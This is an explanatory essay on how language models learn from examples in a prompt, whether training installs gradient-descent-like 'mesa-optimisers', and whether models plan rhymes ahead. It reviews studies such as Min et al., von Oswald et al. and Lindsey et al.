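If examples only identify a task, wrong answers in them should not matter much. To test this, we could give randomly labelled examples to a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative with 90 per cent accuracy. If the model relies on what it learned about reviews in pretraining, it will still score about 90 per cent. If it learns from the examples which label goes with which kind of review, it will fall to about 50 per cent. Reversing every label would be a clearer test, because a model that learns from the examples would then fall to about 10 per cent.

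Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran the experiment on six language models, including GPT-3, using each in two ways. The 26 datasets covered tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and answering multiple-choice questions. Prompts normally had 16 examples. Random labels lowered nearly all the scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

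Examples whose labels were all wrong were still usually much better than no examples. Min and colleagues tested two of the models on both kinds of task, and in three of the four combinations, wrong labels preserved at least 92 per cent of the benefit of correct ones. The exception was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, which scored nearly 10 points lower on classification with wrong labels than with correct ones.

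Other features of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels from inputs. When the examples no longer paired inputs with labels, the model did about as badly as with no examples, or worse. The Bayesian account predicts these results, because a few reviews marked "positive" or "negative" show that the task is to judge sentiment even if every mark is wrong.

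The most surprising result came from MetaICL, a model with extra training in learning from examples. Random labels in the examples lowered its score by less than one point. Min and colleagues suspected that the extra training had taught it to use easy cues, such as the format, and ignore how inputs were paired with labels. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's conditions for producing a learned learner included a varied series of tasks. MetaICL was trained on such a series, but it apparently became better at recognising tasks.

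The random-label result has limits. Several of the models scored no better than chance on many datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their scores much. The averages also hide large differences, such as a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a set of financial news. Min and colleagues mention later work by Kim and co-workers, who found that reversing the labels substantially lowers classification scores. Reversed labels would not have affected a model that used the examples only to identify the task. The models seem to combine prior knowledge of a task with information from the labels, and to rely more on prior knowledge when the task is familiar.

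More importantly, these were all standard tasks of the kind that pretraining covers. GPT-3 could already recognise a favourable review, so the results don't show whether it could have learned an unfamiliar rule from the prompt. Min and colleagues wrote that their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if learning means picking up the correspondence between inputs and labels, but that they did learn if it includes adapting to the kind of input, the possible labels and the format.

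Examples can also bring out text that a model has memorised. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found that prompts with examples in most cases brought out more memorised training data than prompts without them, and that examples without labels brought out the most. Where examples improved performance, the improvement was strongly correlated with the amount of memorised text brought out, though the correlation alone cannot show that memorisation caused it. Brown and colleagues had found that leaving out test items that overlapped with GPT-3's training data made little difference to most of its scores.

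### When a model can do a task it never trained on

Researchers can control a small model's training data, so they can give it a task that is certainly new. A common choice is linear regression. Each training sequence contains pairs of numbers that follow $y = \beta x$, with a hidden $\beta$ that changes from one sequence to the next. The model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. In practice, $x$ and $\beta$ are usually lists of numbers rather than single numbers.

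If the training data contain only a limited set of values for $\beta$, a model can best lower its training loss by working out which of them produced the current sequence. A model that did this perfectly would be useless for a new $\beta$. The training objective therefore favours task location, and it is a little puzzling that models ever do anything else.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies kernel methods, which are much simpler than neural networks because they only learn how to weight a fixed set of functions. As the amount of training data grew, the kernel methods first predicted as if every task were the average one, then found a general solution that also worked for new tasks, and finally memorised the training tasks.

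The general solution was approximately a polynomial of degree three, meaning that it multiplies up to three of the input numbers together. With one number each, and inputs whose squares average 1, a formula of this kind is

$$\hat{y} = x_{\text{new}} \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i y_i$$

If the examples are $(1, 2.5)$ and $(-1, -2.5)$, the average of $x_i y_i$ is 2.5, so the formula gives 5 for a new input of 2, whether or not 2.5 ever appeared as a $\beta$ in training. This is learning in a fairly strict sense, since the rule comes from the examples and not from a list of stored tasks.

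The general solution is only a stage in this progression, and transformers can lose the ability too. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains this loss with a simplified model in which a gate selects between two predictors, one using information stored in the weights and the other using the context. The paper identifies simple properties of the training data that lead the gate to favour the context at first and the weights later. Full transformers trained on similar data behaved the same way.

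The training data can also determine whether a model adapts to its examples or only uses them to switch between tasks it trained on. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a comparison of image models that take example images as a prompt, concludes that most of them only switch. Their training always presented the examples in a regular layout, so the models could identify the task from superficial statistics of the images. An exception was MAE-VQGAN, which trained on figures from research papers. These have no standard layout, and to fill in a missing part the model had to work out how the other parts corresponded. Web text is more like these figures than the regular layouts, which is a reason, though only by analogy, to expect language models to do more than switch between tasks.

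Tests on new tasks have mostly found that prompting with examples does something between teaching a model and telling it which task to do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained a model with GPT-2's architecture on mathematical functions and then prompted it with kinds of function it had not seen. It tended to choose whichever function from its training best fitted the examples. This can give a low error on an unfamiliar task without any new learning, so they warn that success does not prove a model can learn new tasks. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but is not an independent symbolic algorithm.

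Models seem to adapt more easily to new combinations of familiar mechanisms than to new mechanisms. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tests models that predict the next image in small artificial worlds. One model had trained on worlds with a single special mechanism each. When it was tested on a pair of mechanisms that had not appeared together in its training, its accuracy rose from 31.6 per cent with no context to 69.3 per cent after 256 observed moves, with its weights fixed. The paper also tests a new rule, a gate that blocks horizontal movement. Overall accuracy again improved with context, but accuracy on the moves that the gate should have blocked fell, and the model often predicted that the object would pass through.

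*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) offers a theory that fits this pattern. A model may be able to do a long task that never occurred in pretraining if the task breaks down into steps that did. The model locates a familiar subtask at each step, and its errors accumulate over the steps. On this account, a model could do many new things without learning a new elementary skill. Much of what people call learning may work in a similar way, so the theory does not make the ability trivial.

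### An unfamiliar alphabet

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested something close to the alien language that Demski had imagined, using much simpler tasks than literary parody. The inputs were strings in artificial alphabets, so the models could not rely on their knowledge of English. The nine tasks included deciding whether a string of ones and zeros has an even number of zeros, finding a fixed pattern in a string, checking whether one string is another reversed, and checking whether a path leads through a maze. Four models, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, each made 1.89 million predictions on the test data.

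De Wynter uses a definition of "learning" from learning theory, by which a learner has learned a task if its error stays low on new inputs even when they come from a different distribution from the examples. Suppose the examples of the zero-counting task are mostly short strings, and a model does well on other short strings but badly on long ones. The model has picked up something useful from the examples, but it has not learned the task in this sense.

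On inputs like the examples, accuracy rose steadily as the prompt grew and was highest with 50 to 100 examples. This is some evidence against the view that examples only tell the model which task to do. In the nationality example, two or three examples were enough to identify the task, and more barely helped. Gains that continue to the fiftieth example suggest that the model is still extracting information about the rule, though it could also be choosing slowly among many similar candidate tasks.

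The wording of the instructions mattered less as the prompt included more examples. With enough examples, the models did about as well when De Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, so they were getting the task from the examples. But accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the examples, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy differed by up to 31 points between closely related tasks, and simple traditional methods such as decision trees beat the models' average on half of the tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning, but not a robust kind, because the models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt rather than the relations that define the task.

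This is a fair description of the four models, which date from 2023 and 2024. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which by default write long chains of thought before answering, so the results are a poor guide to what the best systems of late 2026 can learn from a prompt. They are more relevant to the question asked in 2020, what a network can do without such extra steps, although these four models had also been post-trained.

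A later test, *CL-bench* (2026), uses tasks that depend on long texts by experts in various fields. The texts contain knowledge that is very obscure or not on the public internet. To check that the tasks required the texts, the researchers gave 1,000 tasks without them to GPT-5.1, then the best-performing model on the benchmark. It solved 0.9 per cent, so any substantial success with the texts must come from reading them. Even so, a model can apply a new rule book using skills it already had, just as GPT-3 used its knowledge of English to write a sentence about screeging.

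Researchers still disagree about how far a new task can depart from the training data before in-context learning fails. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, describes in-context learning as a whole as poorly understood.

### Learning without searching

GPT-3 is a learned learner in the broad sense, but it is still unclear whether it meets Demski's stricter definition. Models can adapt to new values, new combinations and, given enough examples, some new rules, but they often fall back on familiar rules when a new one contradicts them. Even whether a model's weights stay fixed during prompting depends partly on how the computation is described. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that running a transformer on a prompt with context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly different weights.

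Neither kind of learned learner has to be a mesa-optimiser. The regression formula handles tasks that never occurred in training with a few multiplications and an average, without comparing candidate values of $\beta$.

Brown and colleagues suggested that some of their word puzzles require search, because the model has to find the one arrangement of the letters that makes a word. GPT-3 solved 39.7 per cent of puzzles like "opoepnnt", where the first two and last two letters are in place and the middle four can be arranged in 24 ways. It solved 15.1 per cent of puzzles like "criroptuon", where only the first and last letters are in place and the rest have 10,080 distinct arrangements.

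The scores are compatible with a limited search, which would do worse as the number of arrangements grows. But they are also compatible with a model that recognises words from their letters, as people do when they read a misspelled "opponent" without trying out the alternatives, because the second kind of puzzle gives such a model fewer clues. As in the bandit experiments, behaviour cannot distinguish the two explanations.

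The results provide even less evidence about goals. GPT-3 adds when its prompt is full of sums and translates when its prompt is full of French sentences. Any aim that its output serves in these experiments comes from the prompt and disappears with it, and nobody designed the experiments to detect an objective that persists across prompts.

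## Whether training on prediction installs an optimisation algorithm

Researchers could not tell from test scores whether GPT-3 searches for its answers, so some studied transformers small enough for them to analyse the internal computations. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) argue that training a transformer to predict the next item of a sequence installs a gradient-based optimisation algorithm in it, which runs during every forward pass.

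Earlier studies had trained transformers directly on the task under study. In 2022, Garg and co-workers and Akyürek and co-workers used linear regression, in which a network has to infer a hidden linear rule from examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that regression is a convenient test because statisticians already know the best answers. According to the summary in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026), Garg's networks came close to least squares, the standard method of finding the best-fitting linear rule. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts that Akyürek's networks gave nearly the same outputs as gradient descent and ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights.

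Such training forces a network to learn from examples, because every sequence consists of worked examples in the same format. Ordinary text is rarely like this, so Von Oswald and colleagues, some of whom had done regression studies themselves, switched to plain next-item prediction.

### Sequences with a hidden rule

Each item in their sequences is a list of numbers, $s_t$. In the simplest version, a matrix $W^*$ turns each item into the next:

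$$s_{t+1} = W^* s_t + \text{noise}$$

The matrix rotates or reflects the list of numbers without changing its magnitude. The experimenters drew a new random matrix for every sequence, so a network could not do well by memorising one and had to infer the current matrix from the items it had already seen. In harder versions, they showed the network only part of each state, or applied a nonlinear function to the state before multiplying it by the matrix. The training loss was the squared error of the prediction, which suits numbers better than the cross-entropy loss used for language models.

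A statistician would guess a matrix $\Phi$ and measure how badly it fits the sequence so far:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \left\| s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \right\|^2$$

Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that a trained transformer similarly forms a guess $\Phi$ in its activations, improves it by following the gradient of $L_t$, and applies the result to the latest item. $L_t$ would then be a mesa-objective, and the squared error over all the training sequences would be the base objective.

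### One gradient step in one attention layer

The calculation is easiest to follow with single numbers. Suppose the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4, and $\Phi$ is a single weight $w$ that starts at 0. The sequence contains two pairs of neighbours, 1→2 and 2→4. With $w = 0$, the loss is $(2^2 + 4^2)/2 = 10$, and its slope is $-(1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4) = -10$. A gradient step of size 0.2 changes the weight to

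$$w = 0 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2$$

This weight fits both pairs perfectly, and it predicts $2 \times 4 = 8$ for the next number.

An attention layer can reach the same answer. For each position, it computes a *query* and compares it with a *key* at every earlier position. It then adds up the *values* at those positions, weighting each in proportion to how well its key matches the query. In this example, the query can be the latest number, 4, with the first number of each pair as the key and the second as the value.

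| Pair | Key | Value | Score (key × query) | Score × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2→4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |

The last column adds up to 40, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 8. Both calculations multiply the same numbers in a different order:

$$\Big(\eta \sum_{t'} s_{t'+1}\, s_{t'}^{\top}\Big)\, s_t \;=\; \eta \sum_{t'} s_{t'+1}\, \big(s_{t'}^{\top} s_t\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. On the left, gradient descent computes the new weights and then applies them to the latest item. On the right, attention compares the latest item with each earlier one, without computing the new weights explicitly. The equation describes *linear* attention, which uses the scores from these comparisons unchanged. Ordinary transformers first use a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive shares that add up to one. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a linear attention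 layer with suitable weights carries out exactly one gradient step, from any starting guess, at every position in parallel.

The step size of 0.2 happened to reach the answer in one step. With 0.1, the weight would go to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and the prediction to 4, 6 and 7. With 0.5, the weight would go to 5 and then −2.5, moving further from the answer each time. Better predictions therefore usually take several layers, but repeating the same layer does not give ordinary gradient descent, because each position can use only the items before it and so earlier positions contribute results based on less data. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, the resulting algorithm might never settle on the best solution.

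Von Oswald and colleagues constructed an alternative that uses most of the layers to rescale the latest item, which is called *preconditioning*. In the example, the squares of the two keys add up to 5, so the layers rescale the latest item from 4 to $4/5 = 0.8$. A single step of size 1 then gives $(1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4) \times 0.8 = 8$, and it would give the right answer for a sequence of any scale. When the items are lists of numbers, the division involves a matrix, and one attention layer cannot do it exactly, but each layer can improve an approximation. In the example, starting from $x = 4$ and repeatedly adding a tenth of the remaining error, $4 - 5x$, gives 2.4, 1.6, 1.2 and so on, approaching 0.8.

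### What training produced

These constructions show what a transformer could do with well-chosen weights. To see what training produces, von Osswald and colleagues began with networks containing only linear attention and gave them the neighbouring items already paired. A trained single layer reached the same loss as one gradient step with the best step size and starting guess, and its weight matrices showed the construction's pattern. In a six-layer network, each attention head had 3,200 parameters per layer, but a formula with only 16 reproduced its behaviour almost perfectly. Such a simple structure in the weights is better evidence than a match in accuracy because it concerns the algorithm itself.

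Full transformers, with softmax attention and other standard parts, received one item at a time and had to form the pairs themselves. They learned to do this in the first layer, which attended only to the current and previous items. The experimenters confirmed this with *linear probes*, simple formulas fitted to a network's activations to test whether they contain some quantity. A probe could recover item 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output at position 50. When the experimenters hid part of each state, probes could recover the four preceding items. The theory also predicts this, because reconstructing a hidden state takes several observations.

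Later layers seemed to use these pairs. Probes for the next item became more accurate with each layer and with longer contexts, but that would probably be true of any deep network that predicts well, so it is weak evidence of optimisation. Probes for the preconditioned item, the counterpart of 0.8 in the example, also improved with depth. This evidence is more specific, although a probe can find information that a network does not use.

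The experimenters also compared whole networks with their constructed algorithm. As the context grew, the error of a 3-layer transformer fell in almost the same way as that of three steps of the algorithm, and a 7-layer transformer matched seven steps. The match is more convincing because they had tuned the algorithm to minimise its error rather than to imitate the transformers. However, this comparison covers only error curves, which can be similar for different algorithms.

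The most telling result came from giving the networks a task they had never trained on, regression problems written as a sequence, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. The networks had only ever predicted how a system would develop, yet their errors fell as they saw more examples. The proposed mechanism explains why they still did worse than they could have. A layer that pairs all neighbours correctly joins $x_1$ to $y_1$, but it also joins $y_1$ to the unrelated $x_2$, so $n$ examples produce $n-1$ false pairs. Least squares given the same false pairs produced a similar error curve, including a brief rise at the beginning that researchers have also seen in large language models. This shared flaw is stronger evidence for the mechanism than good performance alone would be. Training a single separator token to go between the examples reduced the errors considerably.

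The finding is compatible with the Bayesian account of in-context learning, because least squares with a suitable penalty on large weights gives the most probable matrix under Bayes' rule. It adds a proposal about how a network might calculate the answer.

### Copying as a rival explanation

Another well-known explanation of in-context learning is the *induction head*, a circuit of two attention layers. The first layer attaches to each token a copy of the token before it. The second finds an earlier token whose attached copy matches the current token, and predicts that this earlier token will come next. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the current token is "Mrs", the circuit finds "Dalloway" and raises its probability.

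For lists of numbers, von Oswald and colleagues write the prediction as

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}\, \text{softmax}\left(\beta\, s_{t'}^{\top} s_t\right)$$

A large $\beta$ concentrates nearly all the attention on the best match. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, the scores are again 4 and 8. With $\beta = 1$, the pair 2→4 gets 98 per cent of the attention and the prediction is 3.96. No value of $\beta$ can produce 8, because a weighted average of 2 and 4 cannot exceed 4. The gradient step finds the rule that each number doubles, whereas the induction head can only repeat or average numbers that have already appeared.

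Copying and optimisation both begin by pairing neighbouring tokens, so finding this pairing in a model doesn't show which mechanism it uses. Olsson and co-workers found that when the pairing stage appears in a model training on text, the model also becomes better at learning from its context. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that the stage assembles a small training set for an optimiser, but the finding fits copying just as well.

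Copying in the later layers would need softmax's sharp, nonlinear selection, whereas the constructed optimiser needs linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the items were long lists of numbers, this made very little difference except in the first layer. Copying also becomes much less accurate as the lists get longer, because close matches become rare, while the accuracy of least squares hardly changes. In these networks, the evidence clearly favours least squares.

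Text may favour copying, because words often repeat exactly and a novel has no obvious counterpart to a hidden matrix. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that their sequences are far from language, since they consist of continuous numbers and lack its deep hierarchical structure. They also suggest that training found an optimiser partly because least squares solves these tasks and transformers can approximate it efficiently. The experiments show that training on prediction can produce this algorithm on suitable data.

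### When training arrives at a gradient step

These experiments do not explain how training reaches such an algorithm by small improvements. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines this mathematically for the smallest possible case, a single layer of linear attention and sequences without noise. In these sequences, the matrix multiplies each coordinate by its own factor without changing the coordinate's size.

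They proved that training converges to a layer that performs exactly one gradient step from an initial guess of zero, if the first items of the sequences come from a suitably symmetric distribution, such as one with independent, identically distributed coordinates that average zero. The proof also assumes that the layer's initial weights are zero except where the solution uses them. This makes the solution considerably easier to reach, although layers with random initial weights reached a similar structure in simulations.

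A layer that has learned to take a gradient step may still predict badly. If the first items come from a normal distribution, its predictions are on average only a fifth of the correct value. The reason is that one step size has to serve every sequence. Suppose a coordinate has size $x$ throughout a long sequence. With a step size of $c$, the layer predicts $cx^2$ times the correct value, so the ideal step size would be $1/x^2$. But $x$ varies between sequences while $c$ is fixed, and training settles on the value that minimises the expected squared error:

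$$c = \arg\min_c\; \mathbb{E}\left[x^2 (1 - c x^2)^2\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance, which is also the average of $x^2$, so $cx^2$ is on average one fifth. A small step avoids overshooting on large values of $x$, which dominate the error. The layer predicts correctly only under a stricter condition, for example when each first item has a single non-zero coordinate and that coordinate always has the same size.

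When every sequence begins with a list of ones, the symmetry condition fails. Zheng and colleagues proved that the trained layer then does not perform plain gradient descent, and their simulations suggest that it learns a preconditioned version. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) had reported a similar result for regression, where the best possible single layer takes one preconditioned step. So even in the simplest networks, the algorithm that training finds depends on the statistics of the data. Zheng and colleagues suggest that deeper networks could overcome the poor predictions, but their proof does not cover deeper networks.

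### Whether real language models do this

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that researchers were confusing two claims. The first is that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on a given task. The second is that pretraining on natural text leads to such weights for any well-defined task. They thought the evidence for the first claim gave little support to the second, which they tested on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

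Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result whatever their order. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA eight examples from a news-classification task in ten different orders, its predictions varied, and by more than those of versions of LLaMA trained on the examples with two common variants of gradient descent. This rules out an exact equivalence with gradient descent on the whole set. It is less of a problem for the mechanism in the 2023 experiments, which would also be sensitive to order. That mechanism pairs the end of one example with the beginning of the next, so reordering the examples creates different false pairs.

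Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA's weights with those of the hand-made construction. In the construction, more than 99.99 per cent of the weights that produce queries and keys are zero, but far fewer of LLaMA's are close to zero. This is weak evidence, because different sets of weights can do the same calculation. For example, rotating the coordinates in which a linear attention layer stores its activations would fill in the zeros without changing the results. A better argument is that another model, GPT-J, kept its ability to learn from examples during a stretch of training in which its weights changed steadily, so an explanation that works for only one particular setting of the weights is not enough.

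Finally, Shen and colleagues compared putting up to eight examples in LLaMA's prompt with training it on the same examples by gradient descent. They looked at the ten most likely words under each version. The prompted and trained versions agreed much less than two prompted versions that had seen the examples in different orders. Training on eight examples gave only 42 per cent accuracy on the news task, and it took hundreds of examples to approach what prompting achieved with a few. But von Oswald and colleagues propose that a transformer fits a small linear model in its activations, which is different from training the whole of LLaMA. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate this by training only part of one layer, chosen on the basis of the earlier theories. They could not test every part of the network, and they concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

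Whether training on prediction installs an optimisation algorithm was still an open question in 2026. *High-Dimensional Statistics* calls the idea that each layer takes one gradient step "still-debated". New results on pretrained models make the simplest form of copying less plausible as a full explanation of how they learn from examples in a prompt. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters up to 49 examples of an unfamiliar mathematical function and asked for its value at a new point. With enough examples, the models often came close to Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method that is optimal for these functions. They did far better than a rule that copies the answer from the nearest example, and functions of four variables were no harder for them than functions of one. The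 models must have combined information from several examples, but accuracy alone cannot show whether they used gradient descent, a weighted average of similar examples, or another method.

Other recent work is mathematical. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) built on the finding of Dherin and colleagues that a prompt has the same effect as a small change to some of a transformer's weights. They extended it to every position in the text and to more realistic layers, but checked it only on simple regression tasks. This equivalence follows from a transformer's architecture and would hold for an untrained network too, so it cannot be evidence that training has installed an optimiser. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) considered prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and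 scores for them. They showed that attention can combine these in much the same way as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, although the correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions.

### Building the optimiser into the network

If transformers use several layers to approximate a least-squares fit, a layer that computes the fit exactly should improve them. Von Oswald and colleagues designed such a layer, the *mesa-layer*, partly to test their hypothesis. It keeps two running totals, one of each value times its key and one of each key times itself. In the sequence 1, 2, 4, each number is the key for the next, so the totals are 2×1 + 4×2 = 10 and 1×1 + 2×2 = 5. Dividing the first by the second gives the best weight, 2. When the keys and values are lists of numbers, the totals are matrices and the division means solving a set of linear equations.

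As hoped, a network with one ordinary attention layer to form the pairs and one mesa-layer did better on the synthetic sequences than a seven-layer transformer. Ordinary transformers approached its performance as they got deeper, as one would expect if they were approximating the same solution.

The original mesa-layer was harder to use for language because it had to process tokens one after another, which made training about ten times slower in a model with 400 million parameters. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) introduced a version that can train on many tokens in parallel and can gradually forget old ones. It solves its equations with the conjugate gradient method, which repeatedly improves an approximate solution. They trained language models with up to a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and compared them with transformers that were identical except that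 they used ordinary attention instead of mesa-layers.

The largest MesaNet predicted text about as well on average as the transformer, but it did better near the beginning of a text and worse later. On two of the word-unscrambling puzzles from the GPT-3 paper, with 100 examples in the prompt, it scored 10.1 per cent against the transformer's 7.0. On tasks that involve finding information in the context, it scored 41.8 against 52.3. The mesa-layer's clear advantage on synthetic sequences therefore did not carry over to text. This is some evidence against the idea that language models mainly approximate least squares, but the comparison is confounded because a MesaNet compresses its context into fixed-size totals while a transformer keeps every token.

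Hubinger and colleagues had considered such designs in 2019, calling them *hard-coded optimisation* because programmers supply the optimisation algorithm and the network learns only the objective. They suggested that hard-coding might make mesa-optimisers less likely, since a network that already has a strong optimiser gains less from developing another. It might also let developers specify the inner objective or train it directly, though a learned objective could still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

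MesaNet follows the first half of this plan. Von Oswald and colleagues note that its optimiser is built in, while its objectives are learned during training. The designers chose squared error as the general form, but training determines the keys and values, and therefore what each part of the network fits. These objectives turned out to differ widely between parts of the same layer, so the design gives developers little direct control over them. Comparisons of prediction accuracy and speed cannot show whether the design also discourages the rest of the network from learning to optimise.

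### Whether fitting a linear rule counts

Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, an optimiser must run a search guided by an explicit objective. Ordinary training does this, and a transformer that improves a linear rule by gradient descent seems to do the same on a smaller scale. Von Oswald and colleagues present their networks as a concrete example of mesa-optimisation.

It is too generous to say that a single layer runs an optimisation algorithm. The regression formula that averages $x_i y_i$ over the examples, then multiplies by the new input, is the same as one gradient step from zero with a step size of $1/n$. Averaging and optimising are two descriptions of the same arithmetic. The network does not compare candidates or use the result of one attempt to make a better one. If this counted as optimisation, so would averaging a list of numbers, since the average minimises the total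 squared distance to them.

There is a better case for calling networks with several layers optimisers, because each layer corrects the result of the one before. But in the constructed algorithm, the layers mostly work out a division. The weight that best fits the sequence 1, 2, 4 is 10 divided by 5, and nobody would call a calculator an optimiser for working that out through successive approximations. It is also doubtful that the objective is explicit. An ordinary training program need not compute its loss either, only the gradient, but a programmer can replace its loss function without changing the rest of the program. In these transformers, the squared error is implicit in the way the layers multiply and add, so no separate part can be replaced to give the network a different objective.

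On a strict reading of the definition, the one-layer network is not a mesa-optimiser and the deeper ones are borderline cases. Hubinger and colleagues foresaw some of this difficulty, writing that no general and precise definition of an optimiser existed and that producing a mesa-optimiser with the methods of 2019 would probably take an artificial set-up designed for the purpose.

The experiments are nonetheless the best evidence so far that training on prediction alone can produce an algorithm that iteratively improves a solution while the network runs. The sceptics of 2020 had no particular reason to expect this. The algorithm is narrow, because it is limited to linear rules and selects them by how well they fit earlier data. Hubinger and Maxwell had imagined searches through possible continuations, which would require a model to represent words it has not yet written.

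## Whether pretrained models plan ahead when they predict

A poet who wants to end a line on "rabbit" has to think of the word early enough to build a line that leads to it. Researchers who look for this behaviour in language models divide it into two parts. In *forward planning*, a model represents a later word in advance, and this representation causes it to produce that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to the planned one.

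### Why decoding a future word is not enough

Most early studies looked only for information about future text in a model's activations. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) define a model as planning if someone can decode upcoming content from its activations before the model writes it. They tried to reconstruct the next paragraph of a text from Llama 3.2 3B's activations at the preceding paragraph break. The reconstructions were about as close to the real paragraph as the text a model writes after seeing only the paragraph's first five tokens.

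Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that a model may carry information about its later outputs without using it. A probe could predict the distant outputs of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the program doesn't plan.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the objection with short stories. Each model read the first sentence of a story and had to add one that introduced a new animal. For Llama 3 8B, a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt could often predict which animal would appear. They then replaced those activations, in every layer, with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model, the story switched to that animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and the original animal still appeared most of the time, so the models hardly depended on the information the probe had found.

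Forward planning alone is also a weak condition. After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" and later write it because of that representation. But the model would write "is" before it whatever the capital was called. Only backward planning would involve working out how to get to the planned word.

### The rabbit couplet

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence of both kinds of planning in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

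To see how the model produced the second line, the researchers used a *transcoder*, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into *features*. Only a few features are active at any moment, and ideally each stands for a single concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

The researchers then interfered with these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed too, since "like a starving" suits a rabbit but not a habit. They could also make the line end with a word that didn't rhyme, such as "green", by injecting it. According to Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, injection worked in 70 per cent of 25 poems, and the interventions had an effect only at the line break. Lindsey and co-workers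 found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated.

This is strong evidence that a language model can plan several words ahead within its activations. It is weaker evidence that pretraining produces this ability, because Anthropic had also post-trained the model. Outside researchers could not repeat the experiment on a closed model, so they used open ones instead.

### Two studies with different answers

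Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a much simpler method, which let them test 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Suppose a model has read a line ending in "sick" and the experimenters want its next line to rhyme with "pain". They average the model's activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with each word, and take the difference:

$$s = 1.5\,\left(\bar{h}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{sick}}\right)$$

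They add $s$ to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line and let the model continue normally. This technique is called *steering*.

Steered models usually produced the new rhyme about as often as unsteered models rhymed with the original line. The middle of the line often changed too. After a line about a bird's wing, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

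To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. The remaining text does not show that a rhyme is needed, so if the model still tends to choose words with the right sound, the rest of the line must lead towards them. All 23 models chose such words more often than chance. The models also answered questions whose answers were nouns, such as "an eye" or "a heart". Steering them towards "heart" made them write "a" more often and "an" less often, before they reached the noun. Maar and colleagues concluded that such planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters.

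Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion after testing five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. One of their prompts was "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", the more common word. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was correct, doing so in more than 80 per cent of cases.

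In another task, the prompt said that four of five dogs had gone away, and the model had to continue from "Now there". The smaller models wrote things like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but the result did not affect the verb before the number.

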